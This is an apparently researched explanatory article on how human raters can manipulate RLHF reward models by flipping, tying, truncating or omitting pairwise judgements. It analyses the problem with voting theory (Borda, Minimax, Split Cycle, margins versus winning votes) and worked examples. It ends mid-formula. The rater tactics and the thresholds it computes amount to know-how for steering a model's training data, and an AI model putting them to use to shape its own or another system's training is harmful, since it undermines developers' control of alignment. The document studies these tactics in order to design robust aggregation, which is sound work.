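# Strategic ties, truncation and omission by raters in pairwise preference aggregation for reward models

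## From pairwise judgements to a reward model, and how a rater can hold judgements back

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's answers, and developers train the system to produce answers that score higher. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and report which is better, and developers fit the reward model to many such judgements. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps: training a language model that can follow a user's questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model against that reward model.

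Raters disagree, and some may care a good deal about how the system turns out. A rater who wants to steer it can lie about a comparison. Less conspicuously, the rater can name only a favourite, call two answers equal when one seems better, or skip the comparison. The effect of holding back depends on how the developer combines the judgements. Most of the theory on this comes from the study of elections. Few researchers have deliberately withheld judgements and then trained a reward model on the rest, so claims about reward models are often inferences from voting.

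### How raters supply comparisons

A rater is anyone whose comparisons enter the data. Some raters are paid annotators who work through a data vendor, and others are ordinary users who see two answers side by side in a chat application. Lambert considers it an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

The interface limits what a rater can report. Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, offers a "tie" button. Many annotation projects use a Likert scale, on which the rater marks how strongly one answer beats the other. A five-point scale has a tie in the middle. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an eight-point scale in its early work, which has no middle, so a rater who sees no difference must still favor one answer. Developers usually keep only which answer won before training. Meta used the strength of the preference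 to train Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the models grew.

Some raters order more than two answers at once. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, raters ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and the developers broke each ranking into pairs. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36. A rater who named only a favourite among the nine would decide eight of those pairs and leave the other 28 undecided. Image generators such as Midjourney collect incomplete rankings by design, since a user who picks one image out of four does not rank the other three.

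### From comparisons to scores

The standard link between judgements and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding the same number to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter.

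In practice the score comes from a language model with a small extra layer on top, which turns a prompt and an answer into one number. Training adjusts the weights of this model until the judgements in the data are as probable as the formula can make them. That amounts to minimising the following loss, averaged over all recorded comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

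A comparison contributes a loss of about 0.13 if the model already scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer two points below. Each comparison therefore raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, and the changes are largest when the model currently ranks the two answers in the opposite order from the rater.

The loss takes a winner and a loser, and has no input for "equal" or "no answer". A developer who accepts ties must decide how to handle them. One convention, half credit, counts a tie as half a win for each answer. The loss on that tie is smallest when the two scores are equal, so half credit pulls the scores together. A discarded tie has no effect on them. Developers face the same choice with blanks, and make it by default if they never consider it.

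### Pooled comparisons are votes

The Bradley–Terry model fits one set of scores for all raters, as though they shared the same preferences and differed only by noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies voting theory to reward models, that raters often have real disagreements. The fit still returns one score per answer, so it resolves these disagreements by some rule, even if nobody chose that rule. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons and largely avoids the question of how to reconcile them.

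*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the rater's identity as "hidden context", meaning something that affects the judgement but never reaches the reward model. It shows that the fitted scores put answers in the same order as the Borda count, which is an answer's average share of wins against the other answers. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the count in the eighteenth century as an election rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below. Fitting a reward model to a pooled dataset in effect counts each comparison as a vote.

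The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a fit that can give each answer any score. No real project meets all of these conditions. A small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists, does not affect the result. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) shows that with finite data the two orders agree when every pair has received the same number of votes, and may differ when the numbers are unequal. This matters a great deal once raters start skipping pairs, because skipping can make the numbers unequal.

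The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero. This means that the win shares the model predicts for an answer have the same total as the win shares raters gave it. An answer's predicted total increases with its score, so an answer with a larger observed total must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and observed totals to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem on simulated comparisons in which a hidden variable changed the value of some alternatives. The learned scores followed the Borda count closely and differed from the alternatives' average value.

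Borda count rewards an answer for doing well against all the others, which can give a different result from majority rule even when every rater is honest. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues with three answers, 60% of raters prefer the first to the second, 60% prefer the first to the third, and 90% prefer the second to the third. The first answer wins a majority against each of the others, but its shares add up to 1.20 and the second's to 1.30, so the reward model scores the second higher. Borda count also does not measure how much a judgement matters to the rater. In another of their examples, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority and greatly harms the students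 who need the money.

Pooling also discards information that could reveal strategic behaviour, because it keeps only the shares on each pair. A rule that uses only those shares gives the same result if two raters swap some of their judgements, so it cannot identify a rater who always withholds judgement when a particular rival appears. Any method that looks for such patterns needs to keep each rater's judgements separate.

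A real reward model resembles an election less than the theorem's idealised fit does. One network scores every answer to every prompt, so the score of one answer moves with the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for reward models that are linear in fixed features of the answers, in which the fitted model can score one answer above another even though every rater prefers the other. No standard voting rule makes that mistake. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds a difference noted by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig, that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of outputs and changes as the data come in. Voting theory describes the result that pooled judgements push towards, but a trained network may end up near it or, occasionally, far from it.

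### One hundred raters and three answers

A small example for comparing the rules has 100 raters, each of whom compares all three pairs among three answers to one prompt, A, B and C. It adapts one from a mailing list about election methods, where voting reformers argued over ballots that leave some candidates out.

| Number of raters | True ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 48 | A, B, C |
| 12 | B, A, C |
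| 40 | C, B, A |

If everyone reports honestly, the pairs come out as follows.

| Pair | Votes | Margin | Winning votes | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 52–48 | 4 | 52 | B |
| A against C | 60–40 | 20 | 60 | A |
| B against C | 60–40 | 20 | 60 | B |

The margin is the number of raters who prefer one answer minus the number who prefer the other. Winning votes are the number who prefer the winner of the pair. With 100 judgements on every pair, the two measures carry the same information, because the margin is always twice the winning votes minus 100. This equivalence can fail only when some raters give no verdict. The majority label records only which answer won, not by how much. Halpern and colleagues note that many RLHF projects reduce their data to majority labels before training and treat the minority's judgements as noise.

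B beats both A and C, so B is the Condorcet winner, the answer that beats every other answer in head-to-head majority comparisons. Some sets of raters produce no Condorcet winner. Even if each rater has a consistent ranking, majorities can prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

For the Borda count, B's win shares against A and C are 0.52 and 0.60, which add up to 1.12. A has 0.48 and 0.60, or 1.08, and C has 0.40 twice, or 0.80. Dividing each total by two gives the average win share and leaves the order unchanged. Every pair has 100 votes, so the Bradley–Terry fit must give the same order. With C's score fixed at 0, the best fit puts A at about 0.38 and B at about 0.43. The model predicts that B beats A 51.4% of the time and C 60.6% of the time, which add up to B's observed 1.12, as expected from the proof.

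So B ranks first under the Borda count and under rules that select a Condorcet winner, whether they use margins, winning votes or majority labels. It leads A by only 0.054 points, but later training can greatly amplify a small lead. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the ideal case, in which the trained system produces an answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. With β at 50, B's lead multiplies its odds against A by about 15.

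### Misreporting and holding back

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can give voters a reason to misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude from their theorem that raters whose comparisons train a reward model can also have such a reason. For example, the 48 raters who like A best rank B second, and only B is ahead of A. If five of them report that C is better than B, B's total falls to 1.07 and A wins with its unchanged 1.08. But if thirty of them do this, C's total rises to 1.10 and C wins, which is the result they like least.

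Flipping means reporting the reverse of one's true preference on a pair. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, find the same tactic on public leaderboards that rank chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes. Supporters of one chatbot can help it by voting for a weak rival over a strong one. They also describe a less conspicuous tactic, in which supporters abstain on pairs that do not include their favourite, despite having a preference, so that a larger share of their votes concerns the favourite. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, both kinds of influence can be expected in RLHF, where contributors who understand the aggregation rule can affect the outcome by how they label and by which comparisons they provide.

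A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by reporting anything but the truth. Wojtowicz and colleagues state this formally. In simplified notation, for every rater n, whatever the other raters report,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_n(\text{outcome when } n \text{ reports truthfully})\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_n(\text{outcome when } n \text{ reports anything else})\big]$$

where $u_n$ is the value of the outcome by the rater's true preferences. The expectation is there because some rules involve chance. The definition concerns one rater at a time, whereas five raters had to move together to put A first. The group's success nevertheless proves that some single rater can gain. Let the five change their reports one after another. At some point in the sequence the result shifts from B towards A, and the rater who makes that change is better off for it, with the other 99 reports held fixed. The ordinary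 Bradley–Terry fit is therefore not strategyproof.

Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each rater reports a complete set of preferences with no exact indifference. Real raters can withhold judgements, so the "anything else" in the definition has to include ties and blanks as well as lies. Showing that raters gain nothing by lying does not show whether they could gain by withholding judgements.

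Omission means leaving out a judgement that one actually holds. Truncation is one form of it, in which a rater ranks the top answers and gives no judgement among the rest. A tie is different from a blank because it is an explicit report that two answers are equally good. For one of the 48 raters whose true order is A, B, C, the options look like this:

| What the rater does | A against B | A against C | B against C |
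|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | A | A | B |
| Truncates after A | A | A | blank |
| Reports a false tie | A | A | tie |
| Flips the last pair | A | A | C |

In principle, a rater can manipulate rankings more effectively by reversing a preference than by withholding it. When Fleisig and colleagues let simulated manipulators choose ties, voting for one side was almost always better at moving the rankings, and they dropped ties from the search. But reversing a preference is lying, and some voting reformers argue that people who wouldn't do that would still willingly leave a candidate off the ballot. It is also hard to fault anyone for leaving a blank.

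An honest rater can leave the same record as a strategic one. A tie between B and C may come from someone who sees no difference between them, or from one of the 48 misreporting their preference. Blanks are even harder to interpret, because the rater may never have seen the pair, found the two answers impossible to compare, run out of time, or skipped the pair to help A. A developer who logs which pairs each rater saw can set aside the unseen pairs, which are the great majority because raters compare only a tiny fraction of the answers a model could give. The remaining blanks look alike in the data, so a rule that penalises blanks to deter strategy also penalises people who had no opinion.

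Suppose all 48 raters who rank A first leave B against C blank and answer the other two pairs honestly. B still beats A by 52 to 48, and A still beats C by 60 to 40. But C now beats B by 40 to 12, with 48 blanks, so the majorities form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner. The three pairs also no longer have equal numbers of votes, so the Borda theorem no longer guarantees the order of the fitted scores unless the developer fills in the blanks somehow. The result depends on whether the blanks count for nothing, as half a win for each side, as evidence of a near-tie, or as a reason to give the whole comparison less weight. Some of these choices put A first, as the 48 raters wanted, and others keep B first.

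## Counting margins, so that ties and blanks cancel out

One way to treat the 48 blanks is to count each for neither side. Any rule that uses only margins does this, because a blank leaves the margin unchanged. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, call a rule margin-based if it always gives the same result for two elections with the same margins on every pair. Many rules that select a Condorcet winner are margin-based, and so is the Borda count when every voter ranks every candidate. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, is not.

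### The axioms behind margins

A rule that uses only margins is simple, but simplicity is a weak reason to use it. Ding and colleagues therefore looked for principles about the equal treatment of voters that a rule satisfies if and only if it is margin-based. For complete rankings, they need two principles.

Preferential Equality requires the same change of mind to have the same effect whoever makes it. Suppose two raters both place B directly above A, one with the ranking B, A, C and the other with C, B, A. If one of them swaps A and B, the result must be the same whichever rater it was. Instant-runoff voting fails this test. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a Democrat has 40% of the first-place votes, a more extreme Republican 32% and a moderate Republican 28%. The moderate is eliminated and the extreme Republican wins. Some of the Democrat's supporters, who make up 3% of the electorate,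 rank the extreme Republican above the moderate. If they swap the two, the result stays the same, but if an equal number of the extreme Republican's own supporters make the same swap, the moderate wins.

Neutral Reversal requires that two voters with exactly opposite rankings cancel out. In the 100-rater example, the 40 raters who rank C, B, A cancel 40 of the 48 who rank A, B, C. That leaves 8 raters who rank A, B, C and 12 who rank B, A, C, so B beats A by 4, the same margin as before.

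Both principles are open to objection. Ding and colleagues accept that a designer need not treat every swap alike if voters are known to choose their favourite with care and order the rest at random. A tired rater with nine answers to rank may well do this. Ding and colleagues also mention the view that two opposite rankings are a reason to favour the compromise in the middle, here B.

Ties need further principles, because a complete ranking has none. Ding and colleagues follow the usual practice of treating candidates whom a voter leaves off the ballot as tied below the ones the voter ranked. Tiebreaking Compensation then says that if two voters tie the same candidates, and both break the tie in exactly opposite orders, the result stays the same. Neutral Indifference says that a voter who ties everything has no effect. With one more assumption, that copying every voter the same number of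 times changes nothing, only the margin-based rules satisfy both. (If voters can tie only the candidates at the bottom, the list must include Preferential Equality again.)

The proof shows that a tie between B and C counts as half a vote for each. If we copy every rater once, each tie comes from two identical raters. By Tiebreaking Compensation, one of them can put B first and the other C without affecting the result, and repeating this removes every tie. The 48 blanks therefore have the same effect as 24 votes for B and 24 for C. All 48 raters prefer B, so it is as though 24 of them had falsely voted for C. Under any margin rule, two false ties have the same effect as one flipped preference, so the principle that makes ties fair also makes them useful to a strategic rater.

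*Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (Holliday, 2025) bases an election method on this theorem but does not conclude from it that every rule should be margin-based. The axioms concern what voters report, not whether a reported tie is sincere.

### Discarding the weakest defeat

With all 48 raters leaving B against C blank, the pairs come out like this:

| Pair | Votes | Blanks | Margin |
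|---|---|---|---|
| C against B | 40–12 | 48 | 28 |
| A against C | 60–40 | 0 | 20 |
| B against A | 52–48 | 0 | 4 |

Every answer in this cycle loses to another. Minimax, a long-established rule, picks the answer whose worst defeat is smallest. A's worst defeat is by 4, C's by 20 and B's by 28, so A wins. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) derives another rule, Split Cycle, from a different set of axioms. Split Cycle discards the win with the smallest margin in each cycle and selects whatever is then undefeated. Here it discards B's win over A, so A wins again. Holliday notes that many Condorcet methods coincide when there are only three candidates, so switching between them would not make B the winner.

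The 48 raters get their favourite, A, instead of their second choice, B, if at least 25 of them leave the comparison between B and C blank, because C's margin over B then exceeds 4. With 21 to 23 blanks, C already beats B, but this is the weakest defeat in the cycle, so both rules ignore it and B still wins. If raters reverse their preference between B and C instead, 13 are enough.

One advantage of Minimax with margins, as Ding and colleagues point out, is that a new voter who ranks the current winner alone in first place can never make it lose. Minimax with winning votes lacks this property. *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* (Darlington, 2018), a psychologist's defence of Minimax, compares the two versions in a simulation of 10,000 trials. Margins picked the more centrist candidate 2,556 times, and winning votes did so 1,397 times. This result supports using margins when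 ballots are sincere, but it does not address truncation.

### Half credit turns a reward model into a margin rule

Developers do not usually run Minimax on their data. They fit scores, and the fitted scores follow the Borda count when every pair has the same number of judgements. Suppose that n raters have considered answers x and y, that #(x,y) of them prefer x, and that T of them report a tie or leave a blank. Writing M(x,y) for the margin, half credit gives x a win share of

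$$w(x,y) = \frac{\#(x,y) + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{n} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{M(x,y)}{2n}$$

The second step holds because the votes for x, the votes for y and the ties add up to n. Summing over the other K−1 answers gives the total

$$\sum_{y \neq x} w(x,y) = \frac{K-1}{2} + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{y \neq x} M(x,y)$$

The first term is the same for every answer, so the order depends only on the margins. Under the conditions of the Borda theorem, a reward model trained with half credit therefore ranks answers by a margin rule.

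A Borda count has to give half a point for each tie to be margin-based. Ding and colleagues describe a version that gives a candidate a point only for each rival strictly below it, and show that it is not margin-based. If one rater puts A above a tied B and C, and another puts a tied B and C above A, the two rankings should cancel out. Without credit for ties, A gets two points and B and C get one each. With half credit, each of the three gets two.

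In training, a tie enters as a label of one half. With d as the difference between the two scores, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-d)$$

A developer can get the same effect by entering the comparison twice at half weight, once with each answer as the winner. This needs no new kind of model. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), an early project that trained game-playing agents on people's comparisons of short clips, fitted its reward model by cross-entropy, a loss that allows labels of one half as well as zero and one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the fraction of people who preferred each answer as the training label, but with a squared-error loss. Under that loss, the predicted and observed win totals need not match, so the Borda order is no longer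 guaranteed.

Sincere ties seem worth keeping. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) reports that mixing some tied samples into the data improved the reward model, and proves that graded labels reduce a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise. The proof assumes, roughly, that the labels are right on average across raters. Strategic ties break that assumption, as when 48 of them move the label for B against C from 0.60 to 0.36.

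The win totals in the example are then:

| Answer | Everyone honest | 48 raters tie B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| B | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.80 | 1.04 |

A also comes first in the reward model. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts A about 0.05 above C and 0.27 above B. With β at 50, the training strength used earlier, A's lead over B multiplies A's odds against B by more than half a million. With honest reports, training multiplied B's odds against A by about 15.

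Nine of the 48 raters are enough to change the winner. B starts 0.04 ahead of A, and each false tie moves 0.005 from B to C, so eight false ties bring B level with A and a ninth puts A first. A flip moves twice as much, which is why five were enough earlier, but more than 28 flips put C first. Even 48 false ties have the same effect as only 24 flips, so in this example the raters cannot make C win by tying.

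| | Half credit | Minimax with margins |
|---|---|---|
| False ties needed to put A first | 9 | 25 |
| Flips needed to put A first | 5 | 13 |
| Flips that put C first | 29 or more | none |

For a reward model, these thresholds are less sharp than they look. After nine ties, A leads by less than 0.01, so a system that produced A and B equally often before training would produce A only slightly more often afterwards. The earlier false ties also have an effect, since each one narrows the gap by about 0.007 points, which at β = 50 divides B's odds against A by about 1.4.

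Neutral Indifference also holds less fully for a reward model than for an election, because indifferent raters weaken the preference that training acts on, even though they cannot change which answer comes first. Suppose 100 more raters tie all three answers. The margins and the order stay the same, but every win share moves halfway towards one half. If the original 100 are honest, B's lead over A shrinks from 0.054 to about 0.027, and training multiplies B's odds by about 4 instead of 15. A developer could avoid this by dropping raters who tie everything.

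The more serious difficulty is that real datasets rarely have the same n on every pair, and a raw margin treats a pair that few raters saw like one on which most raters were indifferent. Darlington supports margins but notes that a 506–494 result has a margin of 12 and a 10–0 result has a margin of 10, even though the 10–0 result is much stronger statistical evidence that one side is preferred. He accepts this because he thinks the alternative, winning votes, produces worse anomalies. In an election almost everyone sees the same candidates, so low turnout on one pair mostly reflects indifference or truncation, whereas in preference data it may only reflect which pairs the developer sent out.

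### Do truncators need to know the other votes?

A voting system violates the truncation criterion if a voter can gain by ranking only a few top choices. Darlington (2016), in *Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All*, calls this criterion "clearly too severe". The political scientist Dan Felsenthal had found that all 14 of the ranked-ballot systems he examined violate it. Darlington adds that many of the examples of violations assume, unrealistically, that the truncating voter knows exactly how everyone else votes. His *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017) classes the criterion as a guard against manipulation rather than a test of whether a system picks the best candidate. On that view, a violation matters only to the extent that voters could exploit it.

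Darlington's 2018 paper describes one such case, an election with 19 voters and four candidates. Four of the voters change the Minimax winner from their third choice to their first by ranking only their top two candidates. He objects that the sincere votes already contain two Condorcet cycles, which are rare in real elections. The four would also have to know almost exactly how the others were voting, and a wrong guess would probably hurt them. In a large election, the plan would need hundreds or thousands of participants and would be reported in the newspapers.

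Some of this does not apply to the 100 raters. The truncation creates a cycle that is absent from their honest reports. Each rater leaves one comparison blank, so there is no elaborate plan to explain or leak.

We can check the objection about knowledge by varying the other raters' rankings. The true ranking of 48 raters is still A, B, C. Of the other 52, some rank B, A, C (12 in the original example) and the rest rank C, B, A. B comes first in every row below if everyone is honest.

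| Others who rank B, A, C | Minimax, all 48 truncate | Half credit, all 48 truncate | Half credit, nine truncate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | C | C |
| 4 | A and C tie | C | C |
| 5 to 10 | A | C | A |
| 11 to 23 | A | A | A |
| 24 | A and B tie | A | A |
| 25 to 52 | B | A | A |

Under Minimax, the 48 raters need only rough knowledge. Truncating gives them A for any number from 5 to 23, makes no difference from 25 up, and gives them C only in the extreme case of 3. They have to judge correctly that A's margin over C is larger than B's margin over A. Darlington reaches the same condition for voters who bury a rival by ranking it last, and considers it demanding enough to discourage most plots, but for these raters it amounts to knowing that C is a weak answer.

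Under half credit, truncating is riskier if all 48 raters do it. If only ten of the others had ranked B, A, C, truncation by all 48 would have put C first, so the original example is two raters away from backfiring. Darlington's warning that truncators may harm themselves is a serious concern there. Truncation by a group of nine is much less risky, and succeeds if anywhere from 5 to 52 of the others rank B, A, C.

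Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how much a manipulator needs to know by training over 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network saw one voter's preferences and partial information, such as which candidate wins each pair, and chose a ranking to submit. Borda was highly manipulable even with limited information. Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant of the eight methods overall. When voters preferred candidates close to them in a two-dimensional space of opinions, even the best networks could not profitably manipulate either method. The networks had to submit complete rankings, so they could flip preferences but not withhold them, and each controlled only one vote. Within those limits, the results support Darlington's confidence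 in Minimax and count against a reward model with half credit, which follows the Borda count.

Darlington makes no such claim for Borda. He concedes that a Borda voter has only to guess which candidate is the favourite's biggest threat and rank it last. In his example, every voter ranks two major candidates above four minor ones, and one major candidate leads the other by 55% to 45%. If 2.7% of the electorate bury the leader in last place, the other major candidate wins. With half credit, the trailing candidate's supporters could get the same result without lying, by naming only their favourite. Each of them would take two points from the leader instead of four, so just over 5% of the electorate would have to truncate, compared with just over 2.5% for burying. The number of points a truncating rater takes from the second choice also grows with the length of the ranking, from half a point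 with three answers to three and a half with nine, the most that InstructGPT's raters ranked at once.

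## Counting supporting votes, so that blanks add no strength

When the 48 raters left B against C blank, C gained no supporters, since 40 raters prefer C to B either way. The blanks only took votes away from B, which turned a margin of 20 for B into a margin of 28 for C. Some voting theorists and reformers conclude that the strength of a pairwise win should be the number of people who back it, so that a blank cannot strengthen it.

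| Pair after truncation | Votes | Margin | Winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 60–40 | 20 | 60 |
| B against A | 52–48 | 4 | 52 |
| C against B | 40–12 | 28 | 40 |

C's win over B has the largest margin of the three but the fewest winning votes. If Minimax uses winning votes, B stays first, because B's worst defeat has 40 backers, while A's has 52 and C's has 60. More truncation cannot help A, because C never has more than 40 backers against B. The 48 raters also gain nothing from truncating if the other 52 are split differently. Under margins, truncation by all 48 made A win when 5 to 23 of the others ranked B, A, C. Under winning votes, B wins whenever that number is from 3 to 52.

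Flipping still works, and it takes 13 raters reporting C above B to put A first, the same number as under margins, because the two measures agree when nobody leaves a blank. But the other raters can undo a flip more easily under winning votes. Suppose 24 of the 48 flip, so that C beats B by 64 to 36. The 40 raters who rank C, B, A like A least, and they can put B back in first place by reporting a tie between C and B. This takes 13 of them under winning votes and 25 under margins.

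### Who recommends it

Schulze (2017), who invented a widely used Condorcet method, recommends winning votes when every voter has a complete sincere ranking but some withhold part of it for strategic reasons (*A New Monotonic, Clone-Independent, Reversal Symmetric, and Condorcet-Consistent Single-Winner Election Method*). Under his definition, the win with more supporters is stronger, and the number of opponents matters only when support is equal. His method compares two candidates by the strongest chain of wins in each direction, where a chain is as strong as its weakest win. In the example, B beats A directly with 52 votes. The only chain from A to B goes through C and has a strength of 40, so B ranks above A.

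Schulze's position seems to have shifted. He was still updating a longer treatment, *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), in October 2026. Its contents list has no section with this recommendation, and the model election rules in its appendix use margins. It also proves a property for each measure. Opposite ballots cancel out under margins but may not under winning votes. In the earlier example, one rater puts A above a tied B and C, and another reports the reverse. Together they add one supporter to the winning side in each of A's two pairs, but none to the winning side between B and C.

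Winning votes satisfy the voting theorist Douglas Woodall's criterion that a candidate should not win if fewer voters rank it above anyone than rank some other candidate first. Half credit violates this criterion. When all 48 raters who rank A first truncate and ten of the others rank B, A, C, a reward model with half credit puts C first, even though only 42 raters rank C above anything.

Software tends to default to margins. CIVS, an online voting service, offers two rules that order wins by the number of votes in favour, but its default rule uses margins. The Minimax function in pref_voting, a Python library for comparing election methods, also uses margins by default.

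### Burying, and truncation as a deterrent

In *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections*, Green-Armytage defines burying as giving the sincere winner a worse ranking in order to elect someone else. CIVS describes truncation as a weaker form of the same tactic, but under winning votes, truncation can also defend against burying. An example from the mailing-list debate has 100 raters and three answers (voters and candidates in the original). Ninety raters put C last, of whom 46 like A best and 44 like B best. The other ten put C first, with five putting A second and five putting B second.

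A is the Condorcet winner but beats B by only 51 to 49. The 44 raters who favor B can attack A by reporting the ranking B, C, A, which makes C appear to beat A. The 46 who favor A can respond by naming only A.

| What raters do | A–B | A–C | B–C | Winner by margins | Winner by winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are honest | 51–49 | 90–10 | 90–10 | A | A |
| The 44 bury A | 51–49 | 46–54 | 90–10 | B | B |
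| The 44 bury A and the 46 truncate | 51–49 | 46–54 | 44–10 | B | C |
| Both groups name only their favourite | 51–49 | 46–10 | 44–10 | A | A |

If the 46 truncate and the 44 bury A, the answer the 44 like least wins, so the 44 have a good reason not to bury A. Under margins, the same truncation does not deter them, because B still beats C by 34 and A beats B by only 2. To deter the 44, the 46 would have to report that C is better than B, and if they all did so while the 44 buried A, C would beat both A and B.

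The *Minimal Defense criterion*, which Electowiki credits to the voting reformer Steve Eppley, is a general principle behind the deterrent. If more than half of the voters rank Y above X and do not rank X above any other candidate, X must not win. In the third row of the table, 51 raters rank A above B and do not rank B above anything, so B cannot win under any method that meets the criterion. Electowiki lists Schulze's method with winning votes as one such method.

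The deterrent works only if at least 40 of the 46 raters truncate and the 44 expect them to, which is a demanding condition for annotators who work separately and never see one another's judgements. If the threat fails to deter, 90 raters get their last choice. The mailing-list argument is that nobody needs to coordinate, because both large groups can see that ranking their main rival is a risk with no benefit. But then the stable outcome is the last row, in which 90 of 100 raters withhold a judgement they hold. That may be tolerable in an election, where only the winner matters, but a developer who pays for comparisons wants those judgements.

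Deterrence also does not make burying unprofitable in general. *"Winning votes" versus "margins"*, a web page by advocates of range voting (in which voters score each candidate), describes an electorate of 37 supporters of C, 32 of A and 31 of B, who all consider a fourth candidate, D, the worst. The supporters of A and B can defeat C by ranking D second, under both winning votes and margins. If C's supporters also rank D second, D beats everyone.

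In Green-Armytage's simulations of strategic voting, with 99 voters, three candidates and a two-dimensional space of opinions, some group could change the result in its favour in 19% of elections under Minimax and 42% under the Borda count. The best methods he tested, which combine pairwise comparisons with the elimination of candidates who have few first places, were vulnerable in about 4%. These percentages are lower bounds, because he required everyone in the group to cast the same ballot. The sincere rankings had no ties, so the simulations do not show how the two measures treat honest blanks.

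### Blanks can still take strength away

A blank never strengthens a win under this measure, but it can weaken one. Raters can exploit this by withholding a preference that agrees with the majority. The range-voting page gives an example with 20 voters:

| Number of raters | True ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 6 | C, A, B |
| 5 | A, B, C |

A beats B by 11 to 9, B beats C by 14 to 6, and C beats A by 15 to 5. A's win over B is the weakest by either measure, so B wins. The six who like C best prefer A to B. If they rank A first, C second and B last, A beats both rivals. Voting reformers call this "favourite betrayal", because these voters must rank their real favourite below another candidate.

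Under winning votes, the six can get the same result by reporting that C and A are equally good. C then beats A by only 9 to 5, its win becomes the weakest of the three, and A wins. (Five of the six are enough.) Under margins, C's win still has a margin of 4 against 2 for A's win over B, so B stays first. The page presents this as an advantage of winning votes, since the six can get what they want without ranking C below A. In its model of random three-candidate elections, betrayal is the only strategy that works for voters in a cycle 74% of the time under margins and 67% under winning votes. But for a developer worried about strategic ties, the example counts against winning votes, because a false tie changes the winner under winning votes but not under margins.

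Winning votes also penalizes honest indifference. It ranks a 51–49 win as stronger than a 50–0 win with 50 blanks, even though nobody in the second case prefers the loser. If the 50 indifferent raters guessed at random instead, the expected result would be 75–25, a much stronger win. A rater who guesses therefore has more influence than one who truthfully reports a tie. Under half credit, a tie has the same effect on average as a coin flip, so guessing brings no advantage.

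The page describes an even stranger case by Juho Laatu. Of 2,000 voters, 1,000 rank only A and B, in that order, and the other 1,000 rank only C and D, in that order. One more voter who ranks D first and B second makes D the winner under winning votes, although C beats D by 1,000 to 1. The extra vote leaves A and C each with a defeat backed by 1,001 voters, while D's worst defeat is backed by only 1,000. Under margins, D would need about 500 extra votes to win.

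### Keeping a label only if most assigned raters back it

Unequal numbers of raters per pair distort vote counts as well as margins. If a developer shows one pair to 200 raters and another to 60, counting supporting votes makes a 101–99 result on the first pair stronger than a 60–0 result on the second.

This can make truncation work again. Suppose the developer in the 100-rater example shows B against C to 150 raters, drawn in the same proportions, and the other two pairs to 100. If everyone who ranks A first leaves that pair blank, C beats B by 60 to 18. B's worst defeat now has 60 supporting votes and A's has 52, so A wins. Anyone who can influence which pairs the developer sends to raters can influence the result in the same way.

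Dividing by the number of raters who saw the pair avoids this. A simple version for reward modelling keeps the label "x beats y" only if

$$\frac{\#(x,y)}{n(x,y)} > \frac{1}{2}$$

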